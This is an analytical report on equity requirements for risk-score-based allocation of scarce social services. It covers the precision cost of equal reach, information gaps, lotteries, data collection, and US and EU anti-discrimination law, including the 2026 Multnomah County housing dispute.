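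Composite models use a different model for each group, chosen for its past accuracy in that group. They were no more precise than a single model with group cut-offs, and they did less to equalise reach for Hispanic people, particularly on short lists.

The researchers suspect overfitting, in which a model does well on past data partly by luck. When many models are compared on a small group, the one that looks best is likely to have scored well partly by luck. If its precision is overestimated, the group gets too few places to meet its target reach. Suppose that 100 people in a group will return to jail and the target reach is 20%. With an apparent precision of 80%, the group would be given 25 places in order to reach 20 of them. If the model's precision on new people is only 50%, those 25 places will go to only 12 or 13 people who will return to jail, a reach of about 12.5%.

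To test this, the researchers resampled the data so that the Hispanic share of the population ranged from 5% to 38%. The composite models did poorly when the share was low and caught up with the single model once the share passed 20%. This supports the explanation, although the number of people in need probably matters more than their percentage. A county ten times the size could have enough data on a group that makes up 5% of its population.

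### Why the price may have been small

Rodolfa and colleagues offer two possible explanations, both conjectures. One is that the programmes could help only a small share of the people in need, so the cut-off was high, in a range of scores where many people just below it would also suffer the outcome. An agency can swap people across such a cut-off without losing many correct selections. On a longer list, the cut-off falls among lower scores, where each extra place adds less reach, so the agency has to move more places to close the same gap.

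We can use the formula at the start of this section to estimate roughly how similar the swapped people must have been. Suppose that half of those who return to jail in Johnson County are White, and that reach is 36% among them and 24% among everyone else. Equalising reach would move about 50 of the 500 places, or 10%. Precision would then fall by less than one percentage point only if the people who lose places are less than 10 percentage points more likely to return to jail than those who gain them. Such a small gap is quite plausible for people close to the cut-off.

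But a short list doesn't guarantee a small loss. The invented county helps only 160 of 10,000 households and still loses 6.25 points, because risk drops from 50% to 30% at the cut-off. The loss also depends on whether the next people in line face nearly the same risk, which an agency can check by comparing past outcomes just above and just below the cut-off in each group.

The study's data offer only limited support for the first explanation. When the researchers varied the length of Johnson County's list, precision with and without the adjustment stayed almost identical at every length they tried. If the adjustment reduces precision more on longer lists, the effect should have started to appear, unless even the longest list was too short.

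The other conjecture is that the models predicted about equally well for each group. If an agency's records contain much less information about one group, that group will start with lower reach, and the agency will have to select people with lower scores from that group to find enough who are in need, which will add more false positives. The study did not test this by varying the quality of prediction.

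### How far the finding can be trusted

The high p-values are weaker evidence than they may seem. A p-value of 0.84 doesn't mean an 84% chance of no effect, and a small study can produce a high p-value even when the loss is real.

The result also depends on how the researchers compare the lists. Suppose that an agency tests a requirement in five periods and gets these precision figures:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
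|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the requirement | 50% | 46% | 53% | 48% | 51% |
| With the requirement | 49% | 46% | 51% | 48% | 50% |

The requirement never improves precision, and the average loss is 0.8 points. A test that treats the two rows as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.6, because precision varies more from period to period than between the lists. A paired test, which uses the difference within each period, gives about 0.1. The four-setting study describes its tests only as t-tests for the differences, so its p-values could come from either method.

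The cohorts are also not fully independent. Johnson County's data cover a little over six years, so ten one-year outcome periods must overlap, and the same bookings count in more than one test. The same is true of San Jose's nine cohorts. A t-test that ignores the overlap will overstate how precisely the study measured the change.

The size of the change is the more useful result. The average loss was below one percentage point in all four settings, which is good evidence against a large loss in programmes like these. The loss could still be a few people per list, which some agencies would consider negligible and others would want to know about.

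None of the four programmes allocated housing or rent money. San Jose was choosing buildings to inspect, and DonorsChoose was never a partner in the research. Where the study gives the size of the pool, the lists covered between about 3% of students in El Salvador and 11% of buildings in San Jose. The base rates were at least 12%, compared with 2% among tenants facing eviction in Allegheny County. When an outcome is that rare, risk may fall quickly after the top hundred names, and the number of people in need may be too small to set reliable group totals. Rodolfa and colleagues also leave open what happens when an agency must satisfy several equity measures, or equalise reach by race and sex at the same time.

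Lamba and colleagues later found, again, that group cut-offs caused a negligible loss of precision. The same three researchers studied the same four problems, so this is a check on the method more than an independent replication. They also added group cut-offs to models that already used other fairness methods. This made reach more equal, but precision was no better than with cut-offs alone, so the other methods added no benefit.

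The Los Angeles housing study by Tang and colleagues offers more independent support, because it comes from a different team and concerns homelessness directly. Giving minority groups priority in housing lowered the estimated success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, or about three people a year. But the study equalised access to housing instead of reach, and there was only a small gap to correct.

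Singh and colleagues found that standard fairness rules performed poorly, but those rules left many places empty. Their results seem to point the other way, but are therefore weak evidence of how much performance is lost by requiring equal reach on a full list.

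## Recognise when the cost will be large, and what else can be changed

Equal reach reduced precision by less than one percentage point in all four programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues tested, but the loss can be much larger elsewhere. In theory, an agency can lose almost all of its correct selections if its records describe one group well and another badly. When an agency can select very few people, a modest difference in risk between groups can also become a large difference in selection rates. In either case, the agency may do better by adding places, collecting better data or holding a lottery.

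### When the records describe one group better than another

Suppose a second county has 1,200 households of long-term residents and 1,200 of newcomers, and 60 households in each group will lose their homes. The county has years of records on the long-term residents, so its model can pick out 120 of their households with a 50% risk, including all 60 that will lose their homes. It has no useful records on the newcomers, so every newcomer household gets a score of 5%, the group's base rate. The scores are calibrated within each group, and there are 110 places.

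| Requirement | Places for residents | Places for newcomers | Correct selections | Reach among residents | Reach among newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 0 | 55 | 92% | 0% |
| Equal selection rates | 55 | 55 | 30 | 46% | 5% |
| Equal reach | 10 | 100 | 10 | 8% | 8% |

The county has to help 100 newcomer households chosen at random to find five in need. Compared with the original list, equal reach helps five more newcomer households in need and 50 fewer resident households in need.

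Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that this pattern is general. They define an information gap as a larger share of the better-recorded group scoring above any high score the agency picks. When there is such a gap and the two groups have the same base rate, equal reach gives the group with poorer records at least as many places per head as the better-recorded group. Equal reach is therefore stricter than equal selection rates, and a larger information gap moves more places to the group with poorer records.

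They also show that the price of fairness, which is the number of correct selections without the requirement divided by the number with it, has no upper limit. In the example this ratio is 5.5. If each group had 12,000 households and still only 60 in need, every newcomer household would score 0.5%, and the list with equal reach would include about one household in need instead of 55.

Few agencies have records this lopsided, but the rental assistance model in Allegheny County was also far better at identifying people who had been homeless before than people becoming homeless for the first time. Requiring equal reach for these two groups would probably cost much more than requiring it across racial groups.

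#### Two requirements with a limited price

Bachmat and Livni Navon propose two less strict requirements. The first, proportional fairness, comes from research on dividing resources between competing users. With two groups of equal size, it requires the list that maximises the number of correct selections in one group multiplied by the number in the other. A list that finds nobody in one group gives a product of zero, so the requirement rules it out. If the groups differ in size, the larger group counts for more.

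Proportional fairness always keeps at least half of the correct selections when the two groups are the same size. If the sizes differ, the guaranteed share equals the population share of the group that would get more places without the requirement. If well-recorded residents made up only a tenth of the county, for example, the requirement would be guaranteed to keep only 10% of the correct selections.

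The second requirement, achievable equal opportunity, is that each group gets the same share of the correct selections it would have if it got every place. In the second county, those maximums are 55 for residents and 5.5 for newcomers. The list then keeps at least half of the correct selections when there are two groups, and at least a fifth when there are five.

In the second county, both requirements give each group 55 places and keep 30 correct selections. They differ more in the first invented county, where the model can pick out high-risk households in both groups:

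| Requirement | Places for A | Places for B | Correct selections | Reach in A | Reach in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 40 | 80 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Proportional fairness | 112 | 48 | 78 | 35% | 14% |
| Achievable equal opportunity | 81 | 79 | 72 | 25% | 20% |
| Equal reach | 70 | 90 | 70 | 22% | 22% |

Proportional fairness sacrifices little here because it leaves most of the gap in place. Achievable equal opportunity closes most of the gap but doesn't count need that the model cannot detect. A county could therefore satisfy achievable equal opportunity every year without collecting better records on newcomers, and poor records would reduce the number of newcomers it had to find.

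Bachmat and Livni Navon also simulated a service with places for 1% of people and two groups with the same base rate, one of which had much more varied scores. About 23 people per 10,000 were in need. The list included 1.6 of them without a requirement, 1.3 with proportional fairness and 1.1 with equal reach. (The paper's text gives these figures per 1,000, but its decimals imply 10,000.) Equal reach lost about 30% of the correct selections, which is a large loss but far smaller than the extreme cases in the theory. In another simulation, with places for 15% of people, equalising correct selections per head lost only about 8%. That simulation also used different score distributions, so the longer list may not explain the smaller loss.

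### When places are very scarce

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of giving priority. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next. Under weighted shares, it reserves a fixed portion of places for each category.

Their example uses shelter data from a large North American city, where refugees are more likely than other homeless people to be in families. Suppose the city has permanent housing for 5% of the shelter population and puts families ahead of single adults. Under strict ranking, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else get housing, which Moon and Guha report as a 26% better chance for refugees. Giving 70% of the places to families and 30% to single adults cuts this advantage to 13%. The ranking doesn't use refugee status, so the gap comes entirely from the larger share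 of refugees who are in families.

Moon and Guha argue that the ratio between two groups' rates is closer to what people waiting for housing experience than a gap of 1.1 percentage points, which a policymaker might dismiss. But ratios can change abruptly when places are scarce. If 40% of one group and 1% of another get help, and both rates rise by one point, the difference stays at 39 points but the ratio falls from 40 to about 20. An agency should therefore report both rates as well as their ratio.

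Using weighted shares to narrow a gap in reach can mean losing many correct selections. Suppose the first invented county gives 70% of its places to households with a 50% risk and 30% to those with a 30% risk, drawing lots within each band. It would make about 70 correct selections, the same number as under equal reach, but reach would still be 29% in A and 15% in B. The county would pass over high-risk households in both groups, including B, the group it was trying to help.

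#### Does a more accurate score make inequality worse?

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, argue that scarcity and accuracy together widen the gap between groups. In their model, each person's true risk follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two groups have different averages. The agency sees only a score:

score = ρ × true risk + √(1 − ρ²) × random noise

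Here ρ is fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for pure noise. The agency selects everyone who scores above a cut-off t. In a group with an average risk of μ, the share selected is 1 − Φ(t − ρμ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The table uses group averages of 0.8 and 0.3.

| Cut-off | Fidelity | Selected in the higher-risk group | Selected in the lower-risk group | Ratio |
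|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 4.5% | 1.4% | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 42% | 24% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 20% | 1.4 |

For high cut-offs, the ratio grows roughly as e^(tρΔ), where Δ is the difference between the group averages. Scarcity raises t and accuracy raises ρ, so each increases the effect of the other. The comparison in the table slightly exaggerates the effect of accuracy, because at the same cut-off the noisier score also selects fewer people. If the agency lowered the cut-off to fill the same number of places, the ratio at a fidelity of 0.5 would be about 1.8, still far below 3.2.

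But these are ratios of selection rates, and one group has more need than the other. Suppose the service is meant for everyone whose true risk is above 2.5. With the perfect score, the service reaches all of these people in both groups, even though the selection ratio is 3.2. The noisy score makes selection rates more equal, but with the same number of places, the service reaches only about 20% of the people in need in each group.

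The argument is stronger if the label misses part of one group's need, because a model that predicts such a label more accurately will exclude the group more thoroughly.

Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in two sets of real scores. The 5% of US breast cancer patients with the highest predicted risk of dying within five years included 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of White patients. But Black patients had a higher average predicted risk, 42% compared with 33%, so this difference could simply reflect greater need. The other set covered 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency, each scored by a language model on how often the family's case notes showed no progress towards agreed goals. Giving places to the 5% of families with the highest scores would select 9.1% of those served by inner-city teams and 3.2% of the others.

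The researchers added random noise to both sets of scores to imitate less accurate models, and the ratios shrank. The study does not report reach, so it is unclear whether the noise made either list fairer to people in need.

### Why the measured costs were small, and how to spot a large one

The theory and the field results are consistent. In the second invented county, 91% of the places move to households whose risk is 45 percentage points lower, so precision falls by 41 points. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that the four programmes avoided a large loss because their models predicted about equally well for each group and because many people just below the cut-off were also in need.

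Scarcity can also widen a gap without making the cost of closing it large. The gap depends on who is at the very top of the list, while the cost depends on the risk of the next people in line.

Before it adopts a requirement, an agency can use its own past data to check whether the loss would be large. The table applies four checks to the two invented counties.

| Check | First county | Second county |
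|---|---|---|
| Risk of those who would lose places, and of those who would gain them | 50% and 30% | 50% and 5% |
| Share of places that would move | 31% | 91% |
| Risk of each group's top scorers, as a multiple of its base rate | 19 and 12.5 | 10 and 1 |
| Extra places needed to restore the number of correct selections | 27 (17% more) | 495 (450% more) |

For the first check, the agency should use recorded outcomes instead of scores, because a model may overstate risk in one group. The third check shows whether the model can tell members of the same group apart. A multiple near 1 means choosing the group's highest scorers is hardly better than drawing names at random, as with the newcomers.

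The last check expresses the loss as the number of extra places needed to make it up, which a budget office can use. Under equal reach, an extra place adds 0.375 correct selections in the first county and only about 0.09 in the second. The first county could therefore keep equal reach and return to its original 80 correct selections with 17% more places, while the second would need five and a half times as many places as it has now to do the same.

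Moon and colleagues also recommend testing how the ratio of selection rates changes with the number of places and the accuracy of the score. An agency that expects budget cuts has good reason to do this, but it should report reach alongside the selection rates.

### More places, better data or a lottery

An equity requirement changes who gets the existing places, but an agency may be able to change the number of places or the information it uses to fill them. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, offer a way to compare such investments. They calculate how much good the best possible list would do at each combination of capacity, data and size of benefit, and call the result a welfare surface. If an agency is dividing its budget well between places and surveys, then:

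benefit of one more place ÷ cost of a place = benefit of one more survey ÷ cost of a survey

If the left side is larger, the agency should move money from surveys to places. The same test works for any two investments that the agency can adjust in small steps.

#### How the answer depends on the goal

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues applied this method to a hypothetical cash transfer programme in Ethiopia, using a 2015 survey of 4,694 households. The programme has survey data on 20% of households and pays $100 a year to 5% of them. Surveying a household costs $13 (both amounts are adjusted for local prices). When the goal was to reach as many poor households as possible, expanding the programme did more good than an equally small increase in survey coverage, but cost about eight times as much. The existing balance between surveys and transfers was therefore about right, and a larger budget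 should pay for more of both.

The researchers then changed the goal so that money counted for more the poorer the household was. An extra dollar counted eight times as much for a household that consumed half as much as another. This made it more important to find the very poorest households, and the recommendation became to spend much of the initial budget on surveys. The data and costs were the same in both versions, so the recommendation changed only because the goal did.

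When the researchers also varied the payment size, with survey coverage fixed at 20%, the best plan on a small budget was to pay larger sums to fewer households. Above a certain budget, the best plan switched abruptly to smaller payments for many more households. The switch disappeared when the programme could also choose how many households to survey.

Their other case concerns German job seekers at risk of being unemployed for over a year. Records of past contact with the employment agency provided most of the gain from prediction, and four other types of data added comparatively little. An agency that already has those records would generally do better to help more people than to collect more data. The researchers had no figures for actual costs, so they assumed that each type of data cost as much as expanding capacity by five percentage points.

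Neither case includes an equity requirement, which Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues leave to future work. The German result may hold on average but not for every group. Recent arrivals and school leavers, for example, may have little or no history with the agency, so other data could matter more for them.

#### Paying for data on a poorly recorded group

An equity requirement can change whether collecting better data is worthwhile. Suppose the second invented county can interview all 1,200 newcomer households by giving up 20 places, leaving 90. The model can then identify 120 newcomer households with a 50% risk, as it can for residents.

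| Option | Places | Correct selections | Reach among residents | Reach among newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement, no interviews | 110 | 55 | 92% | 0% |
| Equal reach, no interviews | 110 | 10 | 8% | 8% |
| Equal reach, with interviews | 90 | 45 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Equal reach, no resident loses a place | 1,210 | 110 | 92% | 92% |

If the county cares only about correct selections, the interviews are a waste of money, because it already knows of more high-risk residents than it can help. With the interviews, it would fund 20 fewer places and find 10 fewer households in need. If the county requires equal reach, the same interviews raise correct selections from 10 to 45.

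The interviews would be worth paying for even if they worked much less well. If they only narrowed the search for newcomers in need to 300 households with a 20% risk, equal reach would still yield about 26 correct selections. But newcomers might refuse to take part or be reluctant to tell an official about their problems, so the county should try the interviews on a small sample first.

*Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (2019) also treats screening and aid as parts of one budget. It suggests seeking information about the people for whom it is most likely to change the decision. The second county would therefore interview newcomers but not residents whose risk it can already estimate well.

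#### Drawing lots

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for lotteries for reasons of fairness. They follow the philosopher John Broome, who held that someone with a claim to a scarce good is owed at least a chance of getting it. A person with a slightly weaker claim should have a slightly smaller chance, but a ranking gives them none. They mainly propose a weighted lottery, which draws one name at a time and gives each remaining person a chance proportional to the strength of their claim.

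If the first invented county treated risk scores as measures of how strong each household's claim is, this lottery would have a very large cost. The county could instead draw lots only among the 400 households with a risk of 30% or more, giving each the same chance. Moon and colleagues similarly propose sorting people into broad bands and drawing lots within each band.

| Method | Correct selections | Reach in A | Reach in B |
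|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 80 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Group cut-offs for equal reach | 70 | 22% | 22% |
| Equal lottery among households at 30% or more | 61 | 21% | 17% |
| Weighted lottery open to everyone | 34 | 12% | 9% |

The weighted lottery gives over a quarter of the places to households with a 1% risk because there are 8,800 of them. It narrows the gap mainly by lowering reach in both groups. The banded lottery does much better. Group cut-offs find more households in need than the banded lottery and also make reach equal, but the banded lottery gives every household in the band the same chance regardless of group.

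Ranking has less advantage over a lottery when the scores are unreliable. Jain and colleagues point out that equally accurate models can give the same person very different scores, and that people with unusual or sparse records are more likely to be affected. If all 400 households in the first county faced the same 38% risk, despite being scored in 50% and 30% bands, ranking them would find no more households in need than drawing lots.

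Lotteries can also reduce the number of people refused by every programme. Suppose three programmes each have places for 40% of the same applicants. If all three use the same ranking, 60% of applicants get nothing from any of them. With three separate lotteries, about 22% get nothing.

Research funders, including the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, have used lotteries of this kind to choose among proposals above a quality threshold, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). The drawback is that a clearly weaker proposal can win while a stronger one loses. In the county, a household at 30% could get a place while one at 50% did not.

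Other funders accept the best proposals outright, reject the weakest and draw lots for the rest. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) warns that this makes the cutoffs arbitrary, since a tiny change in score can move a proposal from certain acceptance into the lottery, or from the lottery to rejection. It proposes a lottery in which the chance of selection changes gradually with the score.

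Lotteries are hardest to defend when needs differ sharply, and Moon and Guha acknowledge that ignoring priority may then be ethically or politically impossible. A small lottery near the cut-off avoids most of this problem. Like the random draw in Los Angeles County, it also provides a comparison group for a trial.

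## Check what the law allows

An agency with an equity constraint uses data on people's race or sex to measure how well its service reaches each group. It might also use those measurements to choose between models, or set a separate cut-off for each group. In the United States, measurement is generally lawful, separate cut-offs by race are almost certainly unlawful, and lawyers disagree about whether an agency can use the measurements to choose a model. European law makes measurement harder but leaves slightly more room for preferential treatment.

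### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without enough justification. Setting a different cut-off for each group is disparate treatment on its face, while using a single cut-off for everyone can have a disparate impact.

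In the invented county, taking the highest scores first selects 2% of group A and 1% of group B. A household in B that brought a disparate impact case would first have to show that the ranking causes this difference. The county would answer that the ranking serves a legitimate purpose, finding the households most likely to lose their homes. The household could still win by showing that another method serves the same purpose with less disparity. The county could reply that a list with equal reach serves the purpose less well because it finds fewer households in need. Allegheny County could not say this of either of its two rental assistance models, because they were equally accurate. Disparate impact law therefore gives an agency a reason to test several models by race before it picks one.

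Three sources of law matter most for social services:

- The Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution binds every state and local agency, but forbids only intentional discrimination. An agency that classifies people by race must show that it has a compelling reason and that no milder method would do. The test for sex is less strict but still demanding. For income or housing history, almost any rational reason is enough.
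- Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money.
- The Fair Housing Act covers race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, disability and families with children. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that it also covers disparate impact. The Act can apply to shelters and supportive housing, but a mental health visit is not a dwelling.

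The law therefore allows much more freedom to correct some gaps than others. In Allegheny County, the largest gap was between people who had been homeless before and those who were homeless for the first time. Previous homelessness is not a protected characteristic, so the county could set separate cut-offs for the two groups with little legal risk. Separate cut-offs by race would probably be unlawful, although the racial gap was far smaller.

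### Ricci v. DeStefano and later rulings

The city of New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams for its firefighters and then threw out the results because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that discarding the results was disparate treatment. The city could have discarded them lawfully only if it had strong evidence that using them would have made it liable for disparate impact.

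*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) treats the ruling as an obstacle to correcting an algorithm after someone finds a racial disparity in its results. Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the ruling does not stop an employer from auditing an algorithm and changing it for the future. On Kim's reading, New Haven's mistake was to take something away from people who had already sat the exam. The majority opinion gives Kim some support because it allows an employer to consider, while designing a test, how to give all races a fair opportunity.

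Changing a ranking model between rounds seems similar to designing a test before it is given, while withdrawing a finished list after households have received offers seems closer to New Haven's decision to discard its test results. But *Ricci* interpreted employment law, so it guides a housing agency only by analogy.

The Supreme Court has since become stricter about race. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it struck down racial preferences in university admissions. The Court wrote that, outside universities, it had accepted only two reasons for the government to use race: remedying specific past discrimination that was illegal, and preventing imminent danger in prisons. A general wish to correct a disparity fits neither. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), an employment case, the Court held that members of a majority group do not need extra proof of discrimination.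 *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026) concerned race in the drawing of congressional districts.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) reads *Callais* broadly. In *Secretary-Initiated Investigation of the Multnomah County Homeless Services Department*, Trainor (2026), HUD's assistant secretary for fair housing, quotes the case as holding that race cannot play any part in government decisions, with two exceptions. He adds that good intentions are no defence under the Fair Housing Act.

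Taken literally, "any part" would stop an agency from choosing between two race-blind models by comparing their results by race. None of these cases decided that question. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court said that mere awareness of race does not make a housing policy unlawful if the tools are race-neutral. An agency can defend its choice more easily if it compares the models before ranking anyone, applies one cut-off to everybody and gives up no accuracy. Vajiac and colleagues aimed for higher reach among Black tenants than White tenants. That target would be harder to defend than equal reach because it openly favours one race.

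### Federal policy since 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025 to end disparate impact liability as far as the law permits. The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority and to begin repealing the rules that allow them. The Justice Department repealed its Title VI rule in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports. A month later, the Education Department announced that it would treat harm to one group of students as discrimination only if the harm was intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

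HUD has proposed removing disparate impact from both its fair housing rules and its Title VI rules. In August 2026, X-Caliber's borrower newsletter *HUD Insights* (2026) described the Title VI change as a proposal.

These repeals affect services differently. Title VI's protection against disparate impact existed only in agency regulations, and since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) private citizens have not been able to sue under them. Once an agency repeals its rule, little of this protection remains in the programmes it funds. Under the Fair Housing Act, the protection rests on the Supreme Court's reading of the statute, which neither a president nor HUD can overturn, so tenants can still sue a housing programme for disparate impact.

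States can also enforce their own laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable (National Fair Housing Alliance [NFHA], 2026). A county could therefore face a federal investigation if it corrects a racial disparity and a lawsuit under state law if it does not.

Measurement may become harder even where it stays lawful. *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (Wang, 2026) reports the administration's proposal to stop asking about race in the census. If it were adopted, a county could still compare reach among its own applicants, but it would lose the population figures that show whether a group is missing from the applicant pool.

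#### Conditions on homelessness funding

Federal grants give the administration leverage even before a court rules. In November 2025 HUD announced an overhaul of the Continuum of Care, a grant programme that funds much local work on homelessness, and cut the amount available for permanent supportive housing. Multnomah County, Oregon, expected to lose more than $25 million in the coming year, according to the public broadcaster OPB (2025).

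HUD paused its overhaul of homeless services after a federal court blocked it (InvestigateWest, *HUD says homeless services program overhaul on pause after federal injunction*). Barnett (2026) reports in *Homelessness Agency Shuffles Project List to Include More Housing* that a court had struck down the administration's funding rules by late November 2026, and that the homelessness authority in King County, Washington, rewrote its grant application to include more housing. In a separate case, *King County v. Turner*, Multnomah County has joined about 60 local governments in challenging new conditions on federal grants.

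These cases limit what HUD can demand in return for a grant, but Title VI still applies to every recipient, whatever the terms of the grant agreement.

### Multnomah County's scoring system

Multnomah County, which includes most of Portland, ranks homeless people with a questionnaire instead of a predictive model. Its dispute with HUD is still directly relevant to risk scores, because the questionnaire produces a number and the county sets a cut-off.

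Multnomah County introduced the Multnomah Services and Screening Tool in autumn 2024. The county's *Inventory-Based Threshold Setting and Priority Housing Pool FAQs* (2026) explains that staff set the cut-off from the expected supply of housing and review it every six months. If 200 units will come free and each takes 1.5 referrals to fill, staff look for the score that about 300 households will reach. About a quarter of the people assessed get priority. The same document says the county designed the tool to favour households with the greatest barriers to housing and groups that are over-represented among homeless people, including people of colour, LGBTQ people and people with disabilities.

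HUD opened an investigation in May 2026. According to Trainor's letter, an applicant could earn four points in total for being interested in "culturally specific services" and speaking English as a second language, and one point each for having no income, having been homeless for a year and having a disability. The letter took these values from *In Cities Across America, Homeless Services Are Doled Out Based on Race*, a report by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news outlet.

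A disabled White woman, Michele Mei, had already sued. American Alliance for Equal Rights' *Verified Second Amended Class-Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that she scored 17 when the cut-off was around 19, and that the two points for culturally specific services would have qualified her. If the allegation is right, those points worked like a group-specific cut-off, because applicants who received them needed only 17 points from the other questions.

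The county never gave points for race as such, so the legality of its scoring depends largely on whether interest in a service fairly measures need or stands in for race. In principle, anyone could say they were interested. But Multnomah County's *MSST Common Errors and Data Quality* (2026) lists it as an error when people request services for a community they don't identify with, and the complaint alleges that White applicants who said yes got no extra points. Both details make the question look more like a measure of identity.

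In September 2026 the county said it would stop using race and sexual orientation to set priority for housing. *Portland-Area County Scraps Race-Based Homeless Policy Amid Legal Threats* (Sibarium, 2026) reports that the county's spokeswoman told the *Oregonian* the change would ensure compliance with "shifting guidance and legal interpretation from the federal government". Other officials cited Mei's lawsuit.

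A formal agreement with HUD followed in October. According to *Multnomah County Agrees to Change Housing Rules* (Megaw, 2026), the county had seven days to remove the points for culturally specific services and to replace questions about English as a second language with questions about "language barriers". It must then reassess households still waiting for a decision. The agreement lasts three years, and the county could lose its federal funding if it commits a serious breach. The county denies the allegations, and HUD made no formal finding of discrimination. The settlement therefore sets no legal precedent, although other counties that depend on HUD grants will probably take notice.

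Multnomah County still collects the data it would need to check for disparities. Its *MSST Assessment Revision Request Form* (2026), from March, includes questions about culturally specific services. By August, its *Multnomah Services and Screening Tool* (2026) no longer included those questions but still had questions about race, ethnicity and LGBTQ identity. The county could use the answers to compare who enters the priority pool before and after the change without awarding points for them.

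### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those benefits and services. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks, but never systems that profile individuals, and a personal risk score is a form of profiling. A model that ranks applicants for social housing would almost certainly be high-risk. It is less clear whether an outreach list like the one in Los Angeles would be, because it selects people to contact and does not decide who is eligible.

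Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce them. Public bodies must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, including which groups it might harm, before they first use it. The Act does not specify which fairness measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable, so an agency still has to choose between equal reach and the alternatives.

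The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both backed a new date of 2 December 2027. An agency should confirm the date in the amended text before relying on the delay. The original Act also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

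#### Collecting sensitive data to find bias

Measuring reach by group requires data that European agencies often don't hold. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. This prohibition doesn't cover sex or age, so comparing men with women is legally much easier than comparing ethnic groups.

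The AI Act creates an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data it uses, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias, and it must not share them with other organisations. The Commission has proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

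This exception suits a periodic audit better than a permanent group cut-off. An agency with a separate cut-off for each ethnic group would need every applicant's ethnicity in every round, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data. The GDPR is a further obstacle because it bars automated decisions based on ethnicity or health data without the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily.

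EU equality law is more open to preferences than the American Constitution. The Race Equality Directive covers housing and social protection, and it lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. The limits on these measures come mainly from cases about jobs for women. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women, but in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted one that allowed exceptions for individual men. If the same reasoning applies to services, a fixed cut-off for each ethnic group would be vulnerable to legal challenge, while a preference with individual review might survive.

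### Substitutes for group membership

An agency that can't use race may look for neutral criteria that produce a similar list. Lamba and colleagues found that deleting race from the data is unreliable. Other substitutes can be more effective, but they have different drawbacks.

Suppose, at every level of risk, four in five of A's households live in the west of the invented county and four in five of B's live in the east. The county could require equal reach between the two districts, or go further and adjust the district cut-offs until A and B have equal reach. It could also favour low-income households, which make up 30% of A and 60% of B at every level of risk.

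The county could instead improve its measure of need by interviewing all 240 households with a 30% risk. Suppose it finds that three in five of these households in each group have a 50% risk and the others have none. The county then draws lots among all households with a 50% risk.

| Rule for the 160 places | Correct selections | Reach in A | Reach in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 80 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
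| Group cut-offs for equal reach | 70 | 22% | 22% |
| Equal reach between districts | 74 | 29% | 17% |
| District cut-offs adjusted until A and B are equal | 68 | 21% | 21% |
| Low-income priority adjusted until A and B are equal | 65 | 20% | 20% |
| Better measure of need, same rule for everyone | 80 | 28% | 22% |

Equal reach between districts closes about half of the gap between the groups. Adjusting the district cut-offs closes all of it, but loses 12 correct selections, compared with 10 for group cut-offs. The loss is larger because the rule applies to districts rather than groups, so some B households in the west lose out and some A households in the east gain.

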